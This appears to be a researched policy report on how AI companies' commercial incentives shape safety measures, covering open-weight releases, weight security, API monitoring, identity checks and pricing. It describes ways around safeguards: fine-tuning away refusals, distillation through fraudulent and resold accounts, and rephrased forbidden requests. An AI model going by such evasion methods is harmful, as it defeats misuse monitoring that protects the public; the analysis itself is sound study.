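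Meta soon surpassed Muse Spark 1.2 with Muse Spark 1.3, released on 2 September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the company had not decided whether to publish the new model's weights. In mid-October Meta unveiled an even stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights closed. A few days later it released Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as Muse Spark 1.2. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but requires large companies to negotiate separate terms.

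Meta already had two better models when it gave Muse Spark Open away. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Those reasons would lead Meta to keep Muse Wonder closed, but so would purely commercial ones.

### What changed between April and October

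In April Meta classed Muse Spark as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It could not rule out that releasing the model without them would substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. The model scored well above human experts on some tests, including some on troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

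That conclusion applied to a chatbot that Meta ran itself. Two of the main safeguards, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users over time, are impossible once people have the weights. Meta also left out tests of malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains the model to make it more dangerous, explaining that it assumed users had no access to the weights. The April report therefore gave no grounds for thinking an open release would be safe. Meta said it would report separately on any version with a substantially different use.

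The next reports didn't fill the gap. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) found the same safeguards adequate for a version that Meta again released only inside Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the model that the company began selling through an API in July. By then Meta could not rule out that the model would pose a high risk in cybersecurity as well without safeguards, so the safeguards mattered more as the models improved.

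Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, was an easier case. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. To release the model's weights, Meta did not have to explain how a high-risk model could be safe without monitoring.

Muse Spark Open did require such an explanation. Meta wrote in its October announcement that the model had received additional safety training and had met the company's thresholds for release. According to the model card, a technical summary that Lambert quotes, the training was meant to make the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails." Meta was trying to move more of the protection into the weights. Lambert thinks the training probably lowered the model's score on a general index of AI performance by about one point, which is a small loss.

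Additional safety training makes up for some of the missing filters, but it may not help against someone who retrains the model to stop refusing. Meta's announcement doesn't mention testing this. On the same day, PyTorch, which makes software for building and adapting models, announced that its tools supported further training of Muse Spark Open. Businesses need those tools to adapt the model to their work, but attackers can use them too. Criminals will also ignore Meta's recommendation that anyone deploying the model add their own guardrails.

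The announcement and the earlier reports do not explain how the risk became acceptable without Meta's monitoring. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta may have found a kind of safety training that is hard to remove, which would need evidence from attempts to retrain the model. It may have made the model worse at the dangerous tasks themselves, which would need evidence from tests with the refusals removed. It may also have decided that Kimi K3 and similar models had already made the dangerous capabilities available to everyone, which would need a comparison with models that people could already download.

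Meta's standard may have changed as well. In April it applied its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and in October its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Anyone comparing the two decisions should check whether the two frameworks' thresholds are the same.

The commercial changes are much easier to see. Between April and October, Chinese developers released better free models and Meta improved its own closed models, so Meta had less to lose by publishing Muse Spark 1.2. This doesn't prove that Meta neglected safety. But if Meta routinely publishes each model once it has a better one, its releases will become more capable every year, whether or not its safeguards keep up. On standard tests, Lambert puts Muse Wonder at about the level of Gemini 4 Argon, which Google held back for 13 days. How Meta handles Muse Wonder's weights after launching a successor will be the main test of its policy.

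### OpenAI, Chinese developers and Nvidia

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both were weaker than the models it was selling, and two days later it launched GPT-5, which it kept closed. The open models could attract developers who wanted to run a model on their own machines, and they put few of OpenAI's sales at risk.

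OpenAI did, however, run the kind of test that Meta had left out in April. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that even this version did not reach the level the company classed as high risk. They also compared it with other open models and found that it added little to what people could already do. This is much better evidence for a release than a high rate of refusals, because it still holds if attackers remove the refusals. Its weakness is that OpenAI could test only with the methods of 2025, and attackers have years to invent better ones.

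Some Chinese developers have moved toward keeping their best models closed. Alibaba built a large following by publishing the weights of its Qwen models, but in September 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. It continued to publish smaller ones. ByteDance published a modest model while selling its leading Doubao models through an API. Both companies have large cloud businesses and can sell access to their models, so they have more to lose by giving away their best ones.

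Moonshot and Zhipu, two younger companies, still published Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in July and August 2026. Lambert noted in October that people in the industry were wondering why neither had released anything since, but a gap of two or three months is weak evidence that they are closing their weights too. If they did, the public might be safer, even if their only motive was money. The benefit of closing weights depends on how capable the best published model is, so Alibaba's decision to close its best model protects people very little as long as Moonshot publishes one just as good.

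Nvidia has the opposite incentive, because it sells the chips that models run on. When a model is free, a business can spend more of its budget on computing. Nvidia publishes its own family of open models, Nemotron, and helps distribute other companies' models. It offered Meta's Muse Glimmer on its own trial service the day Meta released the model, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Suppose a free model leads businesses to buy an extra $1 billion of Nvidia's chips, earning Nvidia $500 million in profit. Nvidia would gain from paying a developer up to $500 million to publish the weights. A more capable model would probably sell more chips, so Nvidia's incentive to favour publication grows with the model's abilities, including the dangerous ones. Nvidia might think differently if a disaster led governments to restrict chip sales. Otherwise, its profits give it no reason to want a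 dangerous model kept private.

### Why companies spend too little on preventing theft

Meta says in its April report that it keeps a central inventory of its weights, scores each version by sensitivity, limits who can read or change the files, and watches continuously for signs of theft. It doesn't specify what kind of attacker these measures are meant to stop.

That matters because protection against a dishonest employee costs much less than protection against a foreign intelligence service. American trade-secret law requires owners to take reasonable measures to keep their information secret, but measures that are reasonable against competitors may do little against a state. Suppose a theft would cost a company $400 million in lost business and cost outsiders another $3.6 billion, for a total of $4 billion. The company can buy three levels of security, each building on the one before.

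| Security | Extra cost per year | Yearly chance of theft | Saving to the company | Saving to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | Falls from 20% to 8% | $48 million | $480 million |
| Strong | $25 million | Falls from 8% to 4% | $16 million | $160 million |
| Against leading states | $100 million | Falls from 4% to 1% | $12 million | $120 million |

The company buys only the basic level of security, which costs $10 million and saves it $48 million. The strong level would cost it $25 million and save it only $16 million. Society as a whole would gain from all three levels. So although the company wants to protect its secrets, it leaves an 8% chance of theft each year, when the public would want 1%.

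The gap would be smaller if a state passed the stolen weights to its own companies and they took the victim's customers, since the victim would then have more to lose. The gap would be larger in the case Brundage described, where the public never hears of the theft. Secrecy also makes it hard for investors or insurers to reward a company for better security, because they can't easily tell whether it has avoided thefts or failed to notice them.

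The commercial motive also fades as a model ages. If a newer product reduces the company's loss from a theft to $50 million, even basic security saves it only $6 million a year, which is less than the $10 million cost. The old weights may be just as useful to someone planning an attack. In practice a company would probably protect all its models with the same systems, so it might not save much by neglecting one. But a company that plans to publish a model has especially little to lose if someone steals it first. Meta announced in August that it would publish Muse Spark 1.2, and did so about nine weeks later. There is no sign that it relaxed its security in the meantime. A thief during those weeks could have obtained the model without the additional safety training, while Meta was already preparing to give away most of the model's commercial value.

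## API access and identity checks

A company that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how customers use the model and stop those who misuse it, but monitoring costs money and annoys honest customers. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun asking some customers for government identity documents, and in 2026 they argued publicly over whether to keep records of what businesses ask their models. The identity checks are meant to stop both criminals and competitors who want to copy the models. Stopping competitors may be what makes the checks worth paying for.

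### What a company can do through an API

Suppose a small business builds a chemistry tutor on OpenAI's GPT-5. Whenever a student types a question, the tutor's software sends it to OpenAI's computers with a secret key that identifies the business's account. OpenAI can check that the account is in good standing and within its request limit, then run the model, return the answer, and keep a record of the question and answer. If OpenAI installs a better filter, every customer's next request will go through it.

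OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes what happens if the students start asking about nerve gas. OpenAI rates each request for risk. If the business's requests repeatedly get high ratings, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high ratings continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts the whole business off from GPT-5.

That would be hard on a tutor with 50,000 honest students and one dangerous one. OpenAI therefore recommends that customers attach a code to each request to show which user sent it. The code can be a scrambled email address, which lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI can then delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs more checks, or block that user alone. The codes are optional, though, and a blocked student can return under a new email address unless the tutor prevents it. OpenAI mainly blocks users this way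 for requests about biology and chemistry. Researchers with a good reason to ask about these subjects can apply for less restricted access.

### From GPT-3 to structured access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse, according to its later comment to a US government agency. The following year it had a much more capable model, GPT-3, and decided to sell access through an API instead of publishing the weights.

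OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few except big companies could have used the weights anyway. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do once it had published a model.

Money came first on that list, but OpenAI's early controls were strict for a company looking for customers. It began with a private test for approved users, and its staff had to review every application before it went live. They asked who would use it, how risky it was, and how freely users could generate text. They worried more about applications that let anyone produce unlimited text on any subject than about those that limited the topics or had a person check the results.

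Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named this kind of arrangement in *Structured access* (2022). The developer lets people use an AI system without handing it over. It must restrict what they can do with the system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those restrictions. Shevlane recognised that developers' motives for this were partly commercial, and that it gave them power over the people who depended on their models.

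Distillation is a way around structured access, because the developer has no control over how anyone uses the copied model.

### Why fear of copying pays for identity checks

A fraudster who writes scam emails with a company's model pays the company like any other customer, and most of the harm falls on the victims. A rival who copies the model can take the company's customers. The company therefore has a much stronger financial reason to find the rival than the fraudster.

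In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The developers mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished ones, which produces training material for another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

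Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account's use would have done little. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. An identity check makes this harder, because if each person can verify only one account, 24,000 accounts require 24,000 people or a great many forged documents.

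Anthropic presented the campaigns as a danger to the public as well as to itself. It argued that copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, that authoritarian governments could use the copies for cyberattacks and surveillance, and that the danger would multiply if the copiers published the weights. This last concern is realistic, because Moonshot publishes weights, including Kimi K3's.

The harm from the copying depends on how much it improved the Chinese models, which a count of exchanges doesn't measure. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but it gave no comparison of a model trained with Claude's answers and one trained without them. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three developers, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges.

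*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports two criticisms of Anthropic. Some people called it hypocritical, because AI developers routinely train on copyrighted work and presume that the law allows it. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the copied models are dangerous. Others thought Anthropic wanted tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors. This criticism is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic used the same announcement to argue for the limits on chip exports to China that it already supported. In an April memo, the White House sided with the companies, calling industrial-scale distillation an adversarial threat and promising to help them build defences.

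### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced its identity check for API customers in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), a customer needed a government document from a supported country, and each document could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules, and did not mention copying. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and warned that it could give a false sense of security.

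Some customers suspected another purpose. In October 2025, retube, a user of the forum Hacker News, complained in *Tell HN* about having paid for credits before discovering that GPT-5 required verification, while the older GPT-4o did not. Others replied that OpenAI probably wanted to keep DeepSeek from using its best models on a large scale. One had found that GPT-5 worked without verification if the answer arrived all at once instead of a few words at a time. That restriction could be a safety measure, because a filter can check a complete answer before the customer sees any of it. Another said that customers needed verification to see a summary of the model's reasoning, which fits a fear of copying better. But these reports are anonymous, and OpenAI may have had both purposes.

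By November 2026 the checks had expanded. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the information the company may require from a business, including its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents. Individuals may have to provide a selfie and a photo of their identity document, and can verify only one account or organisation. The page gives no reason for these requirements. Customers who fail verification keep the access they already had.

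Anthropic requires similar documents, but only for certain uses. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives the purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing the company's policies and complying with the law. In May 2026 it also listed signing up from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, which would cover the Chinese developers.

The connection with copying is clearest in Anthropic's February announcement. Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudulent accounts were most often set up through those routes. Distillation was therefore at least part of the reason for some of Anthropic's checks, and it is a reasonable guess that it was also part of the reason for OpenAI's.

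A company's fear of its rivals can lead it to protect other people. Suppose, hypothetically, that identity checks cost a company $10 million a year, with $2 million going to the verification firm and $8 million in lost profit from customers who refuse and leave. The checks save the company $3 million in dealing with criminals, and save the criminals' victims $25 million. The company wouldn't spend $10 million to save $3 million. But if the checks also prevent copying by rivals that would have cost it $20 million, the company saves $23 million in total and keeps the checks, so the victims are protected too.

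### Cutting off rivals, hiding reasoning and reselling accounts

An AI company can use the same access controls to cut off competitors as it uses to stop criminals. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, which made a popular programming tool, less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing power. Neither reason involved misuse. OpenAI's purchase fell through the next month, and Windsurf regained access to Claude under a different owner.

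In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests and for comparing models. A company that thought only about competition would have little reason to make that exception, but it is very useful to the public because an AI company's rivals are among the few organisations with the skill and computing power to test its models thoroughly.

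Companies also hide their models' reasoning. Many recent models write long working notes before they answer, and a rival can use those notes to train its own model. When OpenAI launched its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the notes and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic says that one rival, Moonshot, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Hiding the notes protects the public if it slows the spread of dangerous abilities, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for signs that a model is deceiving its users.

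OpenAI also had a safety argument for hiding the model's notes. It wanted to monitor them for signs of bad behaviour, and thought they would reveal more if it did not train the model to make them presentable. It then didn't want to show the unpolished notes to the public. This is a fair reason to hide them from ordinary customers, but a weak one for hiding them from a few vetted researchers, who could study them without giving rivals much to copy.

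Identity checks establish who opened an account but not who is using it, so an account that has passed them can be resold. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises an investigation by ChinaTalk, a think tank, into the businesses that supply American models to developers in China. Some create accounts in bulk, and others provide phone numbers or false credentials to get the accounts through the checks. The resellers reportedly sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the normal price, partly by using stolen credit cards, free credits and student discounts. They also record customers' requests and the models' answers and sell them as training data. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the size of this market is uncertain.

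An AI company wants to stop resellers who steal from it or help its rivals. It has less reason to stop one who pays full price and keeps no records, but that reseller still makes misuse harder to detect. If it sends 1,000 people's requests through 50 accounts, each account mixes requests from about 20 unrelated people. If it also spreads each person's requests across all 50, an attacker's plan may not be visible in any single account. The company would have to work out that the accounts belong together, which Anthropic says it has built tools to do. When the reseller is a paying customer and nobody is copying the model, this work would mostly benefit people outside the company.

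### Customers who want no records kept

A bank may not want an AI company to keep copies of its clients' accounts, and a law firm may have a duty to protect its clients' documents, so AI companies offer some business customers zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as storing nothing after returning the answer, except where necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse. Filters can still examine each request as it arrives, but the company can't compare it with earlier requests if it has deleted them.

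As with Meta's monitoring of its chatbot, that comparison can reveal a plan that no single request would. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through.

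For these reasons, Anthropic required customers to accept 30 days of retention when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, even if they had zero retention for its other models. Its staff could not normally read the records. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they could not alter recorded each review.

Anthropic lost business because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many companies declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, decided not to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule essential but admitted that it posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)."

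OpenAI didn't follow. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised to keep offering zero retention and described a new system, Private Safety Processing. The records stay on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across related requests and reports the type and severity of any suspected misuse to OpenAI, but not what the customer wrote.

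At the beginning of September, Anthropic softened its rule. Under a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers could store the records in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scanned them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic saying it was responding to customer feedback. OpenAI's announcement probably added to the pressure but can't have been the whole cause, because Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers and Bloomberg reported the plan one day after OpenAI's post.

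Anthropic's rule lost the company customers from the start, so the profit motive never supported it. It lasted 12 weeks in its original form. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default, but it offered eligible customers zero retention for internal applications for a limited time. Anthropic kept the right to withdraw the offer if customers misused it.

The new system may preserve much of the protection. If a thief steals a bank's password and uses its account to plan cyberattacks, the software can still detect this, and the bank will want to know. The system would work less well if the customer were the attacker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so a criminal business would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic's filters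 would still check each request, and the customers it consulted included the largest American banks, which are unlikely to be covers for hackers. Even so, OpenAI's design seems safer against criminal customers, because OpenAI also receives a warning and can act on it.

Some critics fear that AI companies will keep too much data. Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that AI companies have a strong incentive to learn from their business customers' data and eventually compete with them. They cite the Fable 5 rule as evidence that a company with an unrivalled model can change its terms as it likes. Anthropic denies wanting the records for training and says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. It also gave way on the rule within days of their article, presumably because its customers could switch to other providers.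 Their prediction might still come true if one company got far enough ahead of its competitors. Misuse would then be easier to detect, but customers would have little protection against a company that used their records for its own purposes.

### What would make a company loosen its checks

The company in the earlier example spends $10 million a year on identity checks and saves $23 million. Any of three changes could make it drop the checks.

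| Situation | Yearly cost of checks | Yearly saving to the company | Keeps the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10 million | $23 million | Yes |
| The company wants fast growth and counts each lost customer as three times as costly | $26 million | $23 million | No |
| A cheap rival doubles the profit lost from customers who leave, and halves what copying would cost | $18 million | $13 million | No |
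| A technical defence prevents most copying without identity checks | $10 million | $7 million | No |

If the company drops identity checks to pursue growth or because it has found a technical defence, outsiders lose all $25 million of protection. They lose less if it drops the checks because of a cheap rival, since criminals could use that rival anyway.

A push for growth has already coincided with looser checks at OpenAI. The company removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021 and credited its progress on safety, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). Developers still needed approval for large-scale applications (Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, 2021). In March 2023, OpenAI replaced that review with a largely automated system while it was seeking to expand massively, according to TechCrunch (2023).

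Ending the reviews may have been sensible. Peter Welinder of OpenAI had told Axios that the rate of misuse found so far was "really, really low", and reviewing tens of thousands of developers' plans by hand would have been expensive. Automated monitoring can also track what an application does, while a reviewer sees only the developer's plans. But OpenAI would have had the same commercial reason to end the reviews even if they had been preventing serious harm.

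There is less evidence that cheap substitutes weaken identity checks. In October 2025 the commenter retube planned to switch to DeepSeek, which was cheaper and did not ask for a passport, and another commenter noted that neither Google nor Anthropic required identity documents at the time. OpenAI kept its checks and later added more, and Anthropic introduced its own. Evidently neither company was losing enough customers to drop the checks. Data retention was different because the customers who objected included large banks, and a single bank can be worth more than thousands of individual developers.

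No company is yet known to have abandoned identity checks because it found a better defence against distillation. Leicht predicts that fear of distillation will instead lead to more burdensome checks and more restrictions on who can buy access. However, he also reports that many employees of AI companies consider distillation a technical problem that better monitoring and usage rules could solve. Anthropic is working on technical methods that don't require a customer's name. Some recognise the repetitive requests typical of distillation, and others would make Claude's answers less useful for training another model without making them worse for customers.

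If these methods work, they will make it harder for rivals to copy dangerous abilities, which is one public benefit of identity checks. But if companies then drop the checks, the public could lose the other benefit, which is that the company knows who is behind an account used to plan an attack. So far Anthropic has kept both defences. It released Fable 5 with a classifier against copying in June 2026 and was still asking some customers for identity documents in August. An early sign of a reversal would be a company announcing a successful defence against distillation and soon afterwards making its identity checks optional.

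## Price discrimination and scarce computing power

Identity checks can also help a company earn more through price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for much the same product according to what each will pay, as airlines and cinemas do. An AI company that knows who its customers are can charge a bank more than a student for the same model. Some of the information it needs to set these prices is the same information it would use to find criminals, so the extra revenue can pay for a safeguard that the company might not otherwise buy.

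### What a company needs before it can charge different prices

The company first needs market power, the ability to charge more than its costs without losing most of its customers to a competitor. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that when Meta began selling Muse Spark 1.1, a million output tokens cost $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, $50 for its Claude Fable 5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta charged a fraction of that, and Zuckerberg said that other companies' pricing "has very high margins." He had a commercial reason to say so, since he was selling a cheaper product, and a high price can also mean that a model is expensive to run. But if he was right, OpenAI and Anthropic had considerable market power in the summer of 2026.

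The company must also be able to tell its buyers apart. If it offers students a 90% discount without checking who is a student, other buyers will claim to be students too. So it asks for proof, such as a university email address, a company registration number or a passport, and ends up with a record of who opened each account.

Finally, the company must stop people from buying at the low price and reselling to customers who would have paid the high one. Resellers in China reportedly exploit student discounts this way. To catch them, the company can look for accounts that run day and night, share a payment card, or send pieces of the same computer program. An investigator could use the same clues to work out which accounts belong to one attacker.

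However, the company can enforce its prices without reading what customers write. It can count tokens to detect a firm that is using 30 student accounts. Someone who pays the normal price and asks forty questions about growing a virus doesn't reduce the company's revenue, so enforcing prices gives it no reason to read those questions. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't cited pricing as a reason for their identity checks. It may be an additional motive, but outsiders can't tell how much it contributes.

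### How much the checks are worth

Suppose that ten firms would each pay up to 100 for access to a model, that 100 small users would each pay up to 10, and that serving them costs nothing. If the company must charge everyone the same price, it can charge 100, sell only to the firms and earn 1,000. It earns more by charging 10, because it then sells to all 110 customers and earns 1,100. If it can check who its customers are and prevent resale, it can charge the firms 100 and the small users 10 and earn 2,000, so the checks are worth up to 900 to it.

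Now suppose a competitor gives away a weaker model. A firm could get 52 worth of use out of the free model and a small user could get 1. Each will pay only for the extra value of the better model, which is 48 for a firm and 9 for a small user. The best single price is 9, which brings in 990. Separate prices bring in 480 from the firms and 900 from the small users, or 1,380 in total, so the checks are now worth the difference of 390.

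If the competitor's model is just as good and costs 8, nobody will pay the company more than 8, so it earns 880 whether or not it knows who its customers are.

| Situation | Best single price | Earnings at that price | Earnings with separate prices | Most the checks are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 10 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Weaker free rival | 9 | 990 | 1,380 | 390 |
| Equal rival sold at 8 | 8 | 880 | 880 | 0 |

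If the checks cost 500 to run, the company keeps them while it has no close rival and drops them when the weaker free model appears. Dropping them then is dangerous because the company's model may be able to do harmful tasks that the free model can't, and the company no longer asks who its customers are. Once an equally good model is on sale, dropping the checks matters less, unless the competitor has checks of its own.

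The checks also lose their value faster than the company loses business. When the weaker rival arrives, the value of the checks falls by more than half, while the most the company can earn from a single price falls by only a tenth. The company can still sell to all 110 customers, so the number of customers alone would not reveal the problem.

### Selling versions instead of checking identities

The figure of 900 is an upper limit because a company can separate its customers without knowing who they are. In *Versioning Information Goods* (1997), the economist Hal Varian explained that a seller can do this by offering several versions of a product and letting buyers choose among them. For example, a stock-quote service can charge traders for live quotes and sell everyone else the same quotes 20 minutes late.

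Some companies even go to extra trouble to make a product worse. *Damaged Goods* (1996), by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes how IBM sold a cheaper version of a laser printer that differed mainly in having added instructions to slow it down. The paper shows that selling a damaged version can leave everyone better off, since people who would otherwise have bought nothing may buy it.

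Suppose the company in the example, with no close rival, makes a slow version of its model that is worth 8 to a small user and 30 to a firm. It sells the slow version for 8, so a firm that bought it would gain 22. The fast version is worth 100 to a firm and must leave it at least as well off, so the company can charge at most 78 for it. Ten firms at 78 and 100 small users at 8 bring in 1,580. Identity checks would raise this to 2,000, a gain of 420. If the checks cost 500, the company will sell two versions instead.

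Meta similarly offers Muse Spark 1.2 at two prices. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a tier with the same weights and abilities at a substantially lower price, for customers who let Meta train on their requests and the model's answers. Willison reports that the full price is $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. A law firm will probably pay for privacy and a hobbyist may not, so Meta can charge them different prices without seeing any documents.

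This gives Meta a commercial reason to collect conversations from the cheaper tier, which could also help it notice misuse. But an attacker who doesn't want to contribute to Meta's training data can pay the full price, which is $42.50 for ten million output tokens.

Fable 5 resembles a damaged product too, since it is Mythos 5 with some abilities blocked. But Anthropic charged the same price for both, so it was not using the blocks to get more money from customers who wanted the full version.

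### When there are not enough chips

In these examples the company can serve everyone willing to pay, but real AI companies often can't. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but Leicht points out that every additional user of an AI model needs computing power that someone else could have used.

Moonshot's supply of tokens per minute tightened soon after it released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. Some business customers offered commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). These offers were very large for a company with annual recurring revenue of a little over $100 million.

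Suppose the company in the example has no close rival but only enough chips for ten buyers, each of whom uses the same amount of computing power. It charges 100, and the ten firms buy all the capacity. The small users get no access, and neither do any criminals among them who can't afford 100. The shortage limits access, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. The company also has no need for identity checks to set prices, because a price of 100 already keeps out everyone except the firms.

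| Buyers the company can serve | Best earnings from one price | Earnings with separate prices | Most the checks are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 110 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 900 |

With chips for 60 buyers, the company would still charge 100 if it had to choose one price, since 60 customers at 10 would bring in only 600. Identity checks would let it fill the other 50 places at 10 each, adding 500. With chips for all 110, the checks are worth the full 900. New chips therefore end the limit on access, but they also make the checks more profitable.

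The result depends on whether the chips arrive before or after the company has built its checks. If the chips come first, the company's best price drops from 100 to 10, and 100 new customers gain access without showing any documents.

Leicht doesn't expect the shortage to end soon for the best models. He accepts that running a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, but each new frontier model has tended to cost more than the last. If he is right, high prices will keep limiting access to the newest model while last year's becomes cheap. That may give defenders some months to prepare, which helps more against hacking than against biological weapons.

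### The highest bidder may not be the safest

When a company rations by price, its model goes to whoever expects to gain the most from it. Suppose the company has capacity for one more customer. A ransomware gang expects to make 150 by using the model to break into hospitals, and a small hospital group would pay 60 to find the flaws in its own systems first. The gang outbids the hospital group. The gang's bid doesn't reflect what its victims would lose, and the hospital group's bid probably leaves out much of what its patients would gain.

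A company can avoid this by choosing customers for reasons other than price, as Anthropic did when it picked the partners in Project Glasswing and gave them credits. But then it has to turn down money. In the example, a company that reserves the last place for the hospitals gives up 90, and it will be reluctant to keep doing so unless it expects to pay for some of the gang's damage.

High prices might discourage crimes that need a lot of text and earn little from each message. A fraudster who sends a million messages of 500 tokens each needs 500 million output tokens, which would cost $25,000 at the price of Fable 5 and $2,125 at the full price of Muse Spark 1.2. If the fraud brings in $10,000, it is profitable only with the cheaper model. But a scam email doesn't need the best model, so the fraudster will use the cheaper one. A break-in at a bank might need the best model, but the thief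 could expect to earn far more than the tokens cost.

The evidence on all this is thin, because neither price lists nor invented examples measure misuse. To find out whether price tiers affect misuse, researchers would need the number of confirmed cases per million requests in each tier, preferably before and after a price change. They would also need to know how closely the company monitors each tier, because a company that doesn't monitor its richest customers will find very little misuse among them. Without this information, there is no good reason to rely on a high price as a safeguard or to assume that a price cut has made a model more dangerous.

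### Charging the companies that host open models

A developer can charge different customers different prices even for a model that anyone may download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run it on their own equipment because of the cost. Most businesses will instead use a host, a company that runs the model on its computers and sells access. The developer can give individuals the weights for free and charge the hosts.

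Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 sets separate terms for large hosts. Any host that, together with its affiliates, has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, according to the clause quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). A year earlier, the licence for Kimi K2 only required companies with more than $20 million of monthly revenue, or more than 100 million monthly users, to display the model's name.

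Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller cloud companies, and Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* describes Moonshot's attempt to get the same from the largest ones. When the weights came out, seven hosts offered Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison noticed that most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did. Either payments to Moonshot or the cost of running such a large model would explain why they didn't undercut it.

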